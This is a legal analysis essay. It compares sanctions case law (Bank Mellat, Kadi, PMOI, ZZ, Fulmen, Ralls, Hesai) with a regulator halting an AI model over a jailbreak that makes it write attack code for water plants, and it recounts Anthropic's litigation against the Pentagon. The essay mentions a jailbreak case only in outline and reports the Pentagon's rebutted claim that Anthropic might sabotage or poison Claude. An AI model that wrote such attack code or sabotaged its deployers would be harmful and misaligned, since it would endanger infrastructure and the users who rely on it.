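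The allegations were also specific, and the bank knew more about them than the Treasury did. If the Treasury had written to the bank first, the reply might have corrected its mistake about who controlled the bank, and would have shown how the dealings with Novin ended. The right to sue afterwards was a poor substitute for a hearing beforehand, because Mitting's judgment came about eight months into a twelve-month order. Parliament's approval did not make up for the missing hearing either, because the Treasury had not yet named the customers, so the bank could not respond to the allegations about them.

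Lord Reed and Lord Hope, with Lord Carnwath's agreement, thought that Parliament had deliberately left out a prior hearing. It had written a detailed procedure, let orders take effect before it voted on them, and given their targets a right to go to court afterwards. Lord Reed noted that courts usually freeze assets without notice because a warned owner can move them, and he was not sure that the bank would have left its €183 million in London. He also worried that if the duty to consult depends on the circumstances, officials facing an urgent and serious threat would have to guess what the law requires, and a target could sue over disclosure before the officials acted. Lord Hope asked what the Treasury should have told the bank and how it should have protected its secrets, and could find no clear guidance.

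The objection about uncertainty is good, and Lord Sumption's case-by-case approach doesn't really remove it. But urgency was hard to argue on these facts. The United States had frozen the bank's American assets two years earlier, and the dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal recorded that the Treasury had conceded the matter was not urgent enough to justify denying the bank a chance to reply.

### Why singling out one bank was unlawful

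Five judges would have struck down the order even if the Treasury had consulted the bank. A measure that limits a basic right, here the right to enjoy one's property, must pass a four-part proportionality test. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting the right, and the measure must be rationally connected to that aim. There must be no milder measure that could be used without unacceptably compromising the aim, and the benefit must justify the harm.

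Lord Sumption accepted that few aims matter more than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that judges should allow the Treasury a large margin of judgment. But he objected to the choice of target. Ministers had told Parliament that there was a problem with Bank Mellat in particular. He took this to mean that the bank had knowingly helped the weapons programmes, had turned a blind eye, or had unusually poor checks, and Mitting had found none of these. In court the Treasury argued instead that the bank might help without knowing it. But the same was true of comparable Iranian banks that could still do business in London, and a minister had told the House of Commons that traders could use other banks. Lord Sumption called the distinction "arbitrary and irrational" and thought it also left the order with little effect.

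He compared the order to the detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects after 2001. The House of Lords had ruled against that detention in 2004 because British suspects posed a similar threat and the government had not thought it necessary to lock them up in the same way.

Lord Reed read the facts differently. The bank began its checks only once the UN had listed a customer, so they missed customers the UN had not yet discovered. The UN listed Doostan shortly after Mitting's hearing. The UN and the EU had also acted against one bank at a time, as evidence emerged. Few Iranian banks had subsidiaries in London, and most of those that did were already under some restriction, so the order closed a gap in the restrictions. Lord Reed thought there was a rational connection if the order would hinder the weapons programmes to some extent. He added that judges lack expertise in such matters,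 and that the government answers to voters if it gets them wrong. He also denied that the Treasury had really changed its reasons, and thought a change would not affect whether the order served its purpose.

The decision was very close. Lord Hope and Lord Dyson had at first leaned towards Lord Sumption's view, and Lord Neuberger sided with Lord Reed while conceding that the Treasury's arguments were "not particularly strong". Lord Reed's account of the market is more detailed, and it makes "arbitrary" seem too harsh. But it doesn't fully explain why Bank Saderat, which the UN Security Council had told countries to watch, only had to report its transactions at that time. Lord Reed relied on a Treasury official's evidence that the department had considered and rejected milder measures for Bank Mellat, but his judgment doesn't repeat the official's reasons.

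### The damages claim

The order had ended more than two years before the bank won, and an EU asset freeze had taken its place. The bank sued for its losses. *Bank Mellat settles UK sanctions damages claim* (Lester, 2019) reports that the bank first asked for $4 billion and later reduced this to $1.6 billion (about £1.25 billion), plus interest. The claim also involved Treasury orders from 2011 and 2012, according to Landmark Chambers' *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury [2014]*.

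Lord Sumption had warned that losses of this kind can be hard to prove, and no judge ruled on the amount because the government settled in June 2019, on the first day of the trial. *Britain settles sanctions dispute with Iran's Bank Mellat* (Ridley, 2019) quotes the Treasury as saying that the terms were confidential, so the public does not know what the unlawful order cost. The £1.25 billion in news reports is the amount the bank claimed. The bank's lawyers put the government's spending on its defence at £35 million, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Settles $1.6 Billion Damages Claim Brought by Iranian Bank*.

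The bank is under British sanctions again. On 29 September 2025, after UN sanctions on Iran returned, Britain added 71 people and organisations to its list, according to Reuters' *UK publishes new sanctions over Iran nuclear programme* (2025). According to *Bank Mellat (UK)*, an entry in an online record of Iran sanctions, the official ground is that the bank provides or has provided financial services that "could contribute" to nuclear weapons work. This wording covers a bank that helps without knowing it. The law firm Ashurst notes that the government listed several prominent Iranian banks the same day, which makes it harder for any of them to complain of being singled out.

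### Two tests for halting a model

Whether a halt was fair depends partly on whether there was time to hear the company first, and that depends mainly on who already has the jailbreak. In the invented case the passage has not spread, so the regulator could send it to the developer on the first morning and ask for a reply by the evening. A warned developer has little to gain by evasion and would probably start blocking the passage. If strangers were already using the passage against water plants, the regulator would have good reason to halt the model at once and hear the developer afterwards.

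Anthropic had some chance to be heard before the Fable order, through its chief executive's calls with officials, which is more than Bank Mellat got. But Lord Sumption expected the Treasury to give the bank the gist of the case against it, and the calls fell short of that if officials gave as few details as Anthropic says.

The other test is whether the regulator treats the company differently from others that pose the same risk. Anthropic's claim that rival models had the same capability resembles the proportionality argument on which Bank Mellat won. If the tester's passage also works on two rival models, halting only one of the three sends attackers to the others, much as the minister had pointed traders to other banks. A regulator could answer, as Lord Reed did, that it has to start where it has evidence. That answer is weaker for AI models because the regulator can quickly try the passage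 on the rivals, whereas the Treasury had no quick way to search every Iranian bank for hidden weapons buyers.

The comparison with Bank Mellat is weakest on the source of the danger. The bank's services were ordinary, and the risk lay in a few customers and what they were buying. Its careful checks therefore counted in its favour, and it learned most of what it needed to answer the case against it from the customers' names. A model's users can be dangerous too, but part of the risk lies in the model itself. A developer could prove that it had acted in good faith throughout, as Bank Mellat largely did, and still have a model that writes attack code for strangers. Models also differ from one another more than letters of credit do, and a regulator has a sound reason to single out one that is much better at hacking than its rivals.

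A developer can often block a known jailbreak within days, whereas Bank Mellat could not redesign a letter of credit to reveal what was in the crate. The developer could also block hacking-related requests while it works on a fix, so the hospital in the invented case would keep its appointment system. Under the proportionality test, a British regulator that ordered a complete halt would have to explain why a milder measure like that was not enough.

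## EU court rulings on sanctions listings based on secret evidence

When Bank Mellat sued in London, the judges could read the Treasury's secret evidence because the Treasury had it. In two of the main European sanctions cases, the officials who froze the money had never seen most of the evidence, because another government held it and would not release it. The EU's judges had to decide whether such a freeze could stand, and they would probably apply the same standard to a halt under the AI Act.

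### How a name gets on the list

A sanctions listing names a person or group in the annex to an EU regulation, and officials don't need a criminal conviction to make one. Banks across the EU must then freeze the listed person's or group's money, and nobody may give them more.

Names reached the EU's terrorism lists by two routes. For Al-Qaeda and the Taliban, a committee of the UN Security Council kept a list and the EU copied it. A country that proposed a name sent the committee a statement of its case and marked the parts that others could see. The EU usually received only a short summary. For other groups, the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, chose the names unanimously. It could list a group only if a national authority, normally a court or prosecutor, had decided to investigate, prosecute or condemn it for terrorism. The Council also had to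 review every name at least every six months.

By either route, the evidence usually starts with one country's police or intelligence service, which may have got it from an informant, an intercepted call or an ally that attached conditions. That country can share its conclusion with the others without much risk, but sharing the file is riskier because officials in many other capitals would read it and a lawsuit might disclose it to the person it concerns.

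### Reasons and a hearing, but after the freeze

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), an exiled opposition group based near Paris, described its attacks in Iran as legitimate resistance aimed at military targets. The group wrote to the Council when it heard it was about to be listed, but nobody told it what the evidence was. The only reason the Council gave in its decisions was that an up-to-date list was "desirable".

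In December 2006 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts) annulled the listing in *Organisation des Modjahedines du peuple d'Iran v. Council* (Refworld). At the hearing, the judges asked which national decision the listing relied on. The Council named a British ban on the group, but the British government said there were also other decisions, in countries it didn't identify. The judges concluded that they could not review a listing whose basis they could not establish.

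The rulings also allow officials to freeze money without warning, because a first freeze needs a "surprise effect", but officials must give the group specific reasons and evidence at the same time or as soon as possible afterwards. Surprise no longer matters once the money is frozen, so officials must disclose any new evidence and let the group respond before each later decision to keep the group on the list.

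The judges accepted that security might limit what the group could learn, perhaps even which country had acted against it, but not that it could limit what they themselves could see. They left open whether the group's lawyers could see confidential material. The published reasons could be general, partly to protect the group's reputation, as long as the group received the specific reasons privately.

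The Council responded by promising the PMOI a statement of reasons and a month to answer it (Agence Europe, 2007), but it kept the group on the list.

The UN list raised a harder problem, because the EU had not chosen the names. The US Treasury put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a terrorism list on 12 October 2001. The UN committee added him to its own list five days later at US request, and the EU copied the entry two days after that. In 2005 the lower court refused to examine the listing fully, because the Security Council had left the EU no choice. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overruled it in September 2008. According to the judgment, reproduced in NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008), an EU law that carries out a UN decision must still respect fundamental rights, and judges must be able to check that it does.

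*Kadi I* applied the same rule on timing. The Council had told Kadi nothing about the evidence, even after the freeze. It also gave the judges no evidence, arguing that they should not examine it. The judges cited the *Chahal* case to show that courts can protect intelligence sources and still treat the individual fairly. They annulled Kadi's listing but kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that officials could correct their mistakes. An AI developer could win a similar ruling and still have its model switched off for three months, a long time in the AI industry.

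### A passage that France would not show the judges

While fighting the Council, the PMOI also challenged the British ban on which the Council relied. In November 2007 a special British tribunal found that the group was no longer involved in terrorism and called the Home Secretary's contrary view "perverse". The Court of Appeal agreed in May 2008. It had read the government's secret evidence against the group and said that this reinforced its conclusion.

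Britain lifted its ban on the PMOI in June, so the Council needed another national decision to keep the group on the list. France offered a criminal inquiry that Paris prosecutors had opened in 2001. On 15 July the Council used it to maintain the listing, without telling the PMOI beforehand. The Council said the matter was urgent, but it had known since the Court of Appeal's ruling more than two months earlier that the British ban would end.

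The PMOI sued within a week, and the judges ordered the Council to produce its documents. According to the judgment by the Court of First Instance (2008), the Council admitted that it did not know who was under investigation and knew only that they were alleged members of the group. France had sent the other governments three documents about the inquiry, one of which summarised the "main points" for keeping the PMOI on the list. France cited its law on defence secrets and refused to let the judges read that summary, even in private.

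The Council said it had to respect France's wishes. The judges asked why showing the passage to a court would breach confidentiality when showing it to the other member states had not. They held that the Council may not base a freeze on information that a member state refuses to show to the reviewing court, because nobody independent could then check the freeze.

The material that France did release was weak. The inquiry concerned individuals, and nobody had explained why the PMOI should be held responsible for their alleged acts. France claimed in one document that the inquiry proved that judicial authorities had "serious and credible evidence" against the group. The French foreign ministry later wrote to the Council that this conclusion was its own and did not bind anyone else, so it did not come from the prosecutors.

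The court gave judgment on 4 December 2008, one day after the hearing and less than five months after the PMOI sued. By then, every court that had heard the matter had found the listing unlawful, for serious procedural failures or lack of evidence, according to Spaventa in *Case T-256/07, Peoples Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Council*. On the day of the judgment, the Council asked the court to "interpret" the ruling. Agence Europe's *Court insists that OMPI be removed immediately from list of terrorist organisations* (2008) reports that the court refused two weeks later because there was nothing obscure to explain. The Council removed the group in January 2009, and France lost its appeal in 2011.

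The case shows that a government may prefer losing to letting even a court see its reasons. It is poor evidence about the quality of French intelligence, because no judge read the passage France withheld, which may have been convincing.

### The method in *Kadi II*

After *Kadi I*, the European Commission obtained the UN's summary of the case against Kadi and sent it to him on 22 October 2008, giving him until 10 November to reply. He sent documents, pointed out that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him, and asked for the evidence. The Commission could not provide the evidence because it had only the summary. It listed him again on 28 November and responded to his arguments ten days later.

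Kadi sued again and won in the General Court in 2010. The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed, with the support of 13 other member states. They wanted judges to step in only if officials had made an obvious mistake. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), usually called *Kadi II*, rejected the appeals and set out how a court should review a listing:

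1. Officials must give the person the evidence that they hold and rely on, which means at least the UN's summary. They must consider the reply "carefully and impartially", and if necessary ask the UN committee for more information.
2. The reasons must be "individual, specific and concrete". Judges check whether each one is detailed enough for the person to answer.
3. If the person disputes a reason, officials must prove it. The person does not have to prove a negative. Judges may ask for evidence, confidential or not, but officials need only produce enough to support their reasons.
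4. If officials want to keep evidence from the person, the judges decide whether security really requires it. If it doesn't and officials still refuse to disclose the evidence, the judges ignore it.
5. If security does require secrecy, the judges look for a compromise, such as a summary. They must also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not respond to it.
6. One reason is enough to uphold a listing if it is specific, proven and serious enough on its own. It doesn't matter if all the others fail.

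The fourth step lets the government choose whether to disclose its evidence to the other side. No judge can force it to, but if it withholds evidence without good cause, it can't use that evidence to win its case.

The Court of Justice agreed with the General Court's result but not with all of its reasoning. The General Court had treated the failure to give Kadi the underlying evidence as a breach of his rights. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not breach them merely by failing to hand over evidence it had never had. The Commission just had less evidence to prove its case. This is fairer to officials who depend on an ally's evidence, because they may still win if the person has no good answer or if public material is enough.

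The General Court had also dismissed the allegations as vague without properly separating them. The Court of Justice assessed each one separately and found four of the five specific enough. One of those four was only an allegation that people "may have" planned an attack at a certain bank. The judges accepted that officials can base a listing on suspicion, as long as they can show that the suspicion is justified.

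| Allegation | Kadi's answer | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| He directed the Muwafaq Foundation, which had ties to Al-Qaeda's forerunner and joined Al-Qaeda in 2001 | It was a charity that had closed by 1998 | No evidence of the ties |
| In 1992 he hired a man with links to Osama bin Laden to run its European offices | The job was helping refugees, and he had no reason to suspect the man | Too old to justify a listing in 2008 without further support |
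| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the leader, and knew of no such support | No evidence that the statement was accurate |
| People may have planned an attack on a US facility at a Bosnian bank he partly owned | He had invested for commercial reasons, and auditors had found no sign of terrorist funding | No evidence of the planning sessions |
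| Firms he owned in Albania passed money to extremists or employed them | He denied supporting terrorism | The summary named no firms, dates or extremists |

Kadi produced documents showing that the foundation had shut down three years before it supposedly joined Al-Qaeda. The Commission replied that the foundation might still have existed as a legal entity, which was possible but was not evidence that it had joined Al-Qaeda.

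The second allegation came closest to succeeding. Kadi admitted hiring the man, on the recommendation of someone whom the UN also later listed. The judges thought this might have been enough to justify Kadi's first listing, soon after the attacks of September 2001. But by 2008 the evidence was 16 years old, and nobody had added to it. Evidence about an AI model goes out of date much faster. A jailbreak that worked in June would be a poor reason to keep a model switched off in August if the developer had replaced the model's filters in July.

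The judges never saw the American intelligence about Kadi, and they did not find that it was wrong or that he was innocent. The UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012, after he applied to an independent Ombudsperson, so the judgment came too late to affect his money.

The fifth allegation lacks detail, which is the fault a regulator would be most tempted to repeat. If a regulator told a developer only that "a trusted partner" had got past the model's safeguards, the developer would not know which version had failed, when, or what it had produced. Lutnick's order against Fable 5 would probably have failed the test of specific reasons, if Anthropic is right that his letter contained no details. A few sentences naming the version, the date and the kind of code would probably pass the test without including any of the prompt.

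Step six would also help a regulator that has several jailbreaks against one model. The regulator could prove the one that is safest to show and leave the rest out of the case.

### The difference between grounds and evidence

Six weeks before *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice ruled on a British case in which the judges had seen all the evidence but the person concerned had seen almost none of it. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for 15 years with his British wife, and they had eight children. In 2005, while he was in Algeria, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence. When he returned the next year, officials refused to let him in.

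He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where two special advocates argued for him in closed session. He lost, for reasons the tribunal said it could explain "only in the closed judgment". It acknowledged that he had learned little of the case against him, and nothing about the critical issues. The tribunal found his explanations fairly credible on some of the points he did know about, such as trips to Italy and Belgium.

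In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union distinguished the grounds for a decision from the evidence behind them. The state must always tell the person the essence of the grounds. It may withhold evidence whose disclosure would directly endanger somebody's life or reveal how its agencies work, but it must prove that it needs secrecy. This standard is close to the minimum the law lords set in *AF (No 3)*. When the case returned to London, the Court of Appeal held that protecting confidential evidence could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds, according to WLR Daily's report of *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014).

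The distinction between grounds and evidence fits a jailbreak well. In the invented case, the ground is that members of the public can make the model write attack code for water plants, and the evidence is the 200-word passage. A regulator could state the ground in full and still argue about who should see the passage.

*ZZ* is firmer than *Kadi II* about what the person must be told. Under *ZZ*, the person must learn the essence of the grounds "in any event", whereas in *Kadi II* the judges said only that a court may legitimately consider a summary of secret evidence. The two can be reconciled, because a listed person should already have received specific reasons. But *ZZ* concerned an EU citizen's right to enter a member state, and a government could argue that companies are entitled to less. That argument looks weak for a halt under the AI Act, which requires officials to state the exact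 grounds.

The Court of Justice has since applied the rule in *ZZ* to people who are not EU citizens. In 2022 it ruled on the case of a Syrian whose refugee status Hungary had withdrawn because its security agencies, without giving reasons, called him a danger. Hungarian law let him apply to see the file, but he could not use its contents in court, and he had no right even to the substance of the grounds. The Court held this unlawful. In 2024 it ruled the same way on residence permits for non-EU relatives of EU citizens. It added that the national court need not have the power to declassify the file, but must be able to draw conclusions from the state's refusal to disclose it.

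### Fulmen and the rule nobody seems to use

In November 2013 the Court of Justice applied the method of *Kadi II* to a company. The Council had listed Fulmen, an Iranian maker of electrical equipment, for allegedly installing equipment at a secret uranium enrichment site near Qom. The allegation was specific enough for Fulmen to answer, and Fulmen denied it. The Council offered no evidence because, it said, its information came from member states' confidential sources. The Court held that the Council could have given the judges the evidence in confidence or produced a summary. The Council had done neither, so its only allegation against Fulmen was unproven and the listing was annulled.

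The Council had some excuse, because until 2015 the General Court had no rule allowing it to consider evidence without showing it to the other side. Under Article 105 of the court's rules of procedure (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), a party can now submit material separately if disclosure would harm the security or international relations of the EU or a member state. The judges first decide whether the material is relevant and whether it has to stay secret. If secrecy isn't needed, the party must agree to disclose the material or it can't rely on it.

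If the evidence must stay secret, the judges issue an order explaining how they will protect the other side. They may ask for a summary that contains the "essential content". The party that submitted the evidence then has two weeks to withdraw it. The judges may base their ruling on evidence the other side has never seen, but only if it is essential and only as far as strictly necessary. They must bear in mind that the other side had no chance to answer it.

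Unlike the British procedure, Article 105 provides no special advocate, so the judges would have to spot any weakness in the secret material themselves.

Abazi and Eckes (2018, *EU Closed Evidence by Stealth*) argued that the last step is unlawful because it allows a judgment without giving the person even a gist of the secret evidence. They noted that the European Court of Human Rights requires a gist and that most member states do not permit closed evidence at all. They also objected that the court had drafted the rule mostly in private and rebuffed human rights groups that tried to comment. Their claim that everyone is always entitled to a gist is probably too broad, as the British case *Tariq* suggests. It is much stronger for asset freezes, where British judges have required one. The General Court could avoid the conflict by always ordering a summary, which Article 105 allows.

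No published judgment appears to rely on Article 105, so the question may be theoretical. The General Court issued security rules in 2016 for handling material submitted under the article, and its practice rules on EUR-Lex still have a section on the procedure. A party might have submitted something and then withdrawn it, leaving little record. But if the judges had ever decided a case on undisclosed evidence, they would have had to say so in the judgment, and sanctions lawyers would have noticed.

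Article 105 would be unsuitable for most jailbreak cases because the developer needs to see the passage. The General Court could instead hold a private hearing with both parties present.

### Russia listings and public evidence

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU has listed far more people than were involved in the Al-Qaeda cases, and many have sued. The Council generally defends these listings with newspaper articles, company websites and public registers. Anyone can read this material, so the disputes are about what it proves.

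Judges still find some of the evidence for listings too weak. In March 2023 the General Court annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, whose son headed the Wagner mercenary group. The Council had described her as the owner of one of his companies, but she had given up her shares years earlier. As with the second allegation against Kadi, old facts could not support a new listing.

The Council wins more often. The General Court dismissed a challenge by the businessman German Khan in June 2025 (Agence Europe, *EU General Court dismisses appeal of Russian businessman challenging his inclusion*). That December it rejected Gennady Timchenko's application to be delisted (Global Sanctions, *EU General Court rejects Timchenkos’ delisting applications*, 2025). The EU courts had already upheld his earlier listings because he had not distanced himself from Bank Rossiya's activities. This time he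 also argued, unsuccessfully, that a newer listing criterion was unlawful.

That criterion covers leading businesspeople who operate in Russia. The Council can usually prove from public records that someone is a leading businessperson. Broad criteria therefore reduce the need for secret evidence, but they also reach people who have done little or nothing wrong. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by letting a regulator halt any model that scores above a set level on a hacking test. The regulator would never have to show anyone a jailbreak, but it could also halt a very capable model whose safeguards had never failed.

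### Whether states will stop sharing intelligence

Governments warned throughout these cases that strict review would make countries withhold intelligence. In *Kadi II*, the Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom argued that a country that sends the UN its case against someone usually expects confidentiality. They said that if European judges insisted on seeing the evidence, the country might send less of it, or the EU might have to release people its allies considered dangerous.

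France gave up a listing in 2008 to keep one passage secret, which supports this. Abazi and Eckes, who oppose Article 105, agree that distrust was a problem. They write that the judges kept annulling terrorism listings because member states would not show them the evidence, and that this led the court to write the new rule.

The warning seems overstated, though. The rulings don't force a government to reveal its secrets, because it can always withhold the evidence and lose the listing. The pressure may also have improved the UN's own procedure, rather than simply frightening governments into silence. In December 2009, 15 months after *Kadi I*, the Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson to gather information and report on requests for removal from the sanctions list. The first Ombudsperson complained in early 2011 about a lack of access to classified material, and that June the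 Security Council passed a resolution meant to improve that access.

The growth of the Russia lists is weaker evidence against the warning, because the EU has imposed sanctions on a huge scale under these rules but mostly with public material. Nobody outside the agencies can count the terrorism files that governments decided not to send. The apparent disuse of Article 105 is also ambiguous. Governments may distrust even a secure court, or the Council may have learned to manage without their secret evidence.

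A similar problem could arise with AI if the NSA warned the Commission about a jailbreak but refused to hand over the prompt. Under *Kadi II*, the Commission could not defend a halt with the warning alone once the developer had given a detailed rebuttal. But the Commission could use its powers under the AI Act to have independent experts test the model, whereas it could not observe for itself whom Kadi had hired in 1992. If the experts found a similar flaw, the Commission could rely on their result and leave the NSA's evidence out of the case.

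## US courts and classified evidence against companies

The PMOI, the Iranian exile group that got off the EU's terrorism list after France withheld a passage from the judges, also sued in Washington, where the judges could read the secret file but the group could not. US officials acting against an organisation on national-security grounds must normally give it the unclassified part of their evidence and let it reply before they decide. They can show the classified part to a judge alone, in an ex parte, in camera review. The organisation usually gets no gist of that part, and no special advocate contests it.

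### Notice for the group, secrets for the judge

The State Department listed the PMOI as a foreign terrorist organisation in 1997. In 1999 it added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, a political coalition it regarded as the same group under another name. A listing makes it a crime to give a group material support and lets the government freeze the group's money in American banks. Officials had gathered the evidence without telling either group.

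In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that listing the council as a terrorist organization without warning followed the statute but violated the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, and the council had an office in Washington and a claim to a small bank account. Before listing a group like this, officials must warn it, hand over the unclassified evidence and consider a written reply, but they don't have to hand over anything classified. They can skip the warning only if they have a specific reason to think giving it would harm security or foreign policy.

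The court left both groups on the list while the State Department completed the missing steps, and the department then kept them there. In 2010 the court found that officials had not shown the PMOI the unclassified evidence before refusing to delist it, but no American court ever ruled that the secret evidence was wrong. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton removed the group in September 2012, shortly before a court deadline. The PMOI therefore stayed on the American list for 11 years after the 2001 ruling, whereas the EU's Council removed it within two months of the Council's last defeat in court.

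American judges decide how much of a hearing someone is owed by weighing what the person stands to lose, how far extra steps would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much those steps would burden the government. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit appeals court used this test to require more of the government than the D.C. Circuit had. The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity, Al Haramain, partly on classified evidence. The judges held that the Treasury should have tried to offset the secrecy, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. But after reading the file themselves, they concluded that this would not have changed the result, and the charity lost. A developer whose model was halted could cite this case to ask for an unclassified summary in the western states, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

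### Wind farms near a Navy range

The D.C. Circuit applied its rule to a business in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace that the Navy used for training. The committee of officials that reviews foreign purchases told Ralls to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. Ralls had put its case to the committee, but nobody had told it what the alleged danger was.

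The government argued that Ralls had already had a chance to make its case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote for the court that a company can't rebut evidence it has not seen. Ralls was entitled to know what officials planned to do, to see the unclassified evidence and to answer it. The two sides settled the next year.

The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. Judge Henderson read this as protecting the president's conclusion that the purchase was dangerous, but not the procedure he used to reach it. A similar argument may be the best one for a developer halted by an export control letter, since Congress has shielded those decisions from ordinary review too. If the developer won, it would get to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but it might not get its model back.

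### Hesai and the "Chinese military company" label

On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. No company has a right to a government contract, so Hesai relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine. Under it, the government owes a company due process if it damages the company's reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to be considered for contracts.

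In the Hesai case, the Pentagon argued that any error was harmless, but the D.C. Circuit said it could not presume that a reply from Hesai would have had no effect. Because the court found only procedural errors, it returned the decision to the Pentagon without cancelling the label. Nine days later, Judge Rita Lin applied the ruling to Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). As she summarised it, officials who label an organisation a security risk must first notify it, "disclose the unclassified materials" and let it respond in writing, unless they show a particular need for haste.

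A halted developer could show a loss more easily than Hesai could, because a halt stops it from selling its own product. But the rule suits jailbreaks poorly, because it depends on whether evidence is classified rather than on how dangerous it is. American officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The 200-word passage in the invented case came from a private tester, so it is probably unclassified, and the regulator would have to give it to the developer. That is the right result, but it depends on who happened to find the flaw. If the NSA had found the same passage, officials could classify it and withhold it from the only company able to fix the model.

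### The secret filings against TikTok

In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app. TikTok challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit. The Justice Department filed statements by intelligence and law-enforcement officials with long passages blacked out and asked the judges to read the full versions without showing them to TikTok. TikTok objected and proposed that a special master, a neutral person appointed by the court, go through the material and advise the judges.

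The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 using only the public filings, so it did not need the secret versions or a special master. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025, also without relying on the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not relied on it, because secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

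Judges benefit from ruling on the public record because the losing side has had a chance to answer every reason, and anyone can check the reasoning. The judges also avoided deciding whether a company can lose its business because of evidence its lawyers have never seen.

The judges could decide the case without the secret evidence mainly because the TikTok law was based on a prediction. TikTok collected data on about 170 million Americans, and Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but the judges did not require proof of past misconduct and deferred to Congress's view of what China might do. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, which suggests the danger was less pressing than the deadline implied. A regulator whose whole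 case is one jailbreak could not rely on public predictions in the same way, because the developer would dispute whether the jailbreak works and how much it unlocks.

### Four pages about Anthropic

Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon involved no hazardous evidence. In the California case, the government filed its entire record on the public docket. The rulings are useful for thinking about halts because they show how judges treat a national-security claim when the court, the company and the public can all read the government's reasons.

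American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

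Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this ban had no basis in law. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

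He acted under two statutes. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly and sends legal challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits in separate courts on 9 March, and Michael's memorandum was central to both.

### The California ruling

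Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's staff explained in sworn statements that the company can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't see what users ask it. The Pentagon did not dispute this.

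The government's position changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the Pentagon went on to argue that Anthropic might secretly "poison" one of them. But the Pentagon's own testers and outside cloud companies check each version before anyone uses it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The Pentagon also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Judge Lin wrote that only "trust" set Anthropic apart, and the Pentagon said it had lost that trust partly because of the company's statements to the press.

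Judge Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access if the Pentagon had shown it the reasons first. The company saw them only after it had sued. The Pentagon did not claim that it needed to protect sensitive information from Anthropic, and Judge Lin found no urgency that could excuse the lack of notice. She held that this violated due process, citing *Ralls* and the Hesai ruling.

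She also found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which violates the right to free speech. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology", and Michael's memorandum listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Like the U.S. Supreme Court in the census case, she concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

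Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but his letters to congressional committees discussed none. The Pentagon's own rules called for its intelligence chief to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead.

Most of these faults would have been just as easy to find if the memorandum had contained a jailbreak. A regulator can black out a prompt and still publish the date of its risk assessment, the name of the official who wrote it and the milder measures it considered. However, only Anthropic had the knowledge to correct the technical mistake. To do so, it had to know that it was accused of having remote access, but it did not need any secret details.

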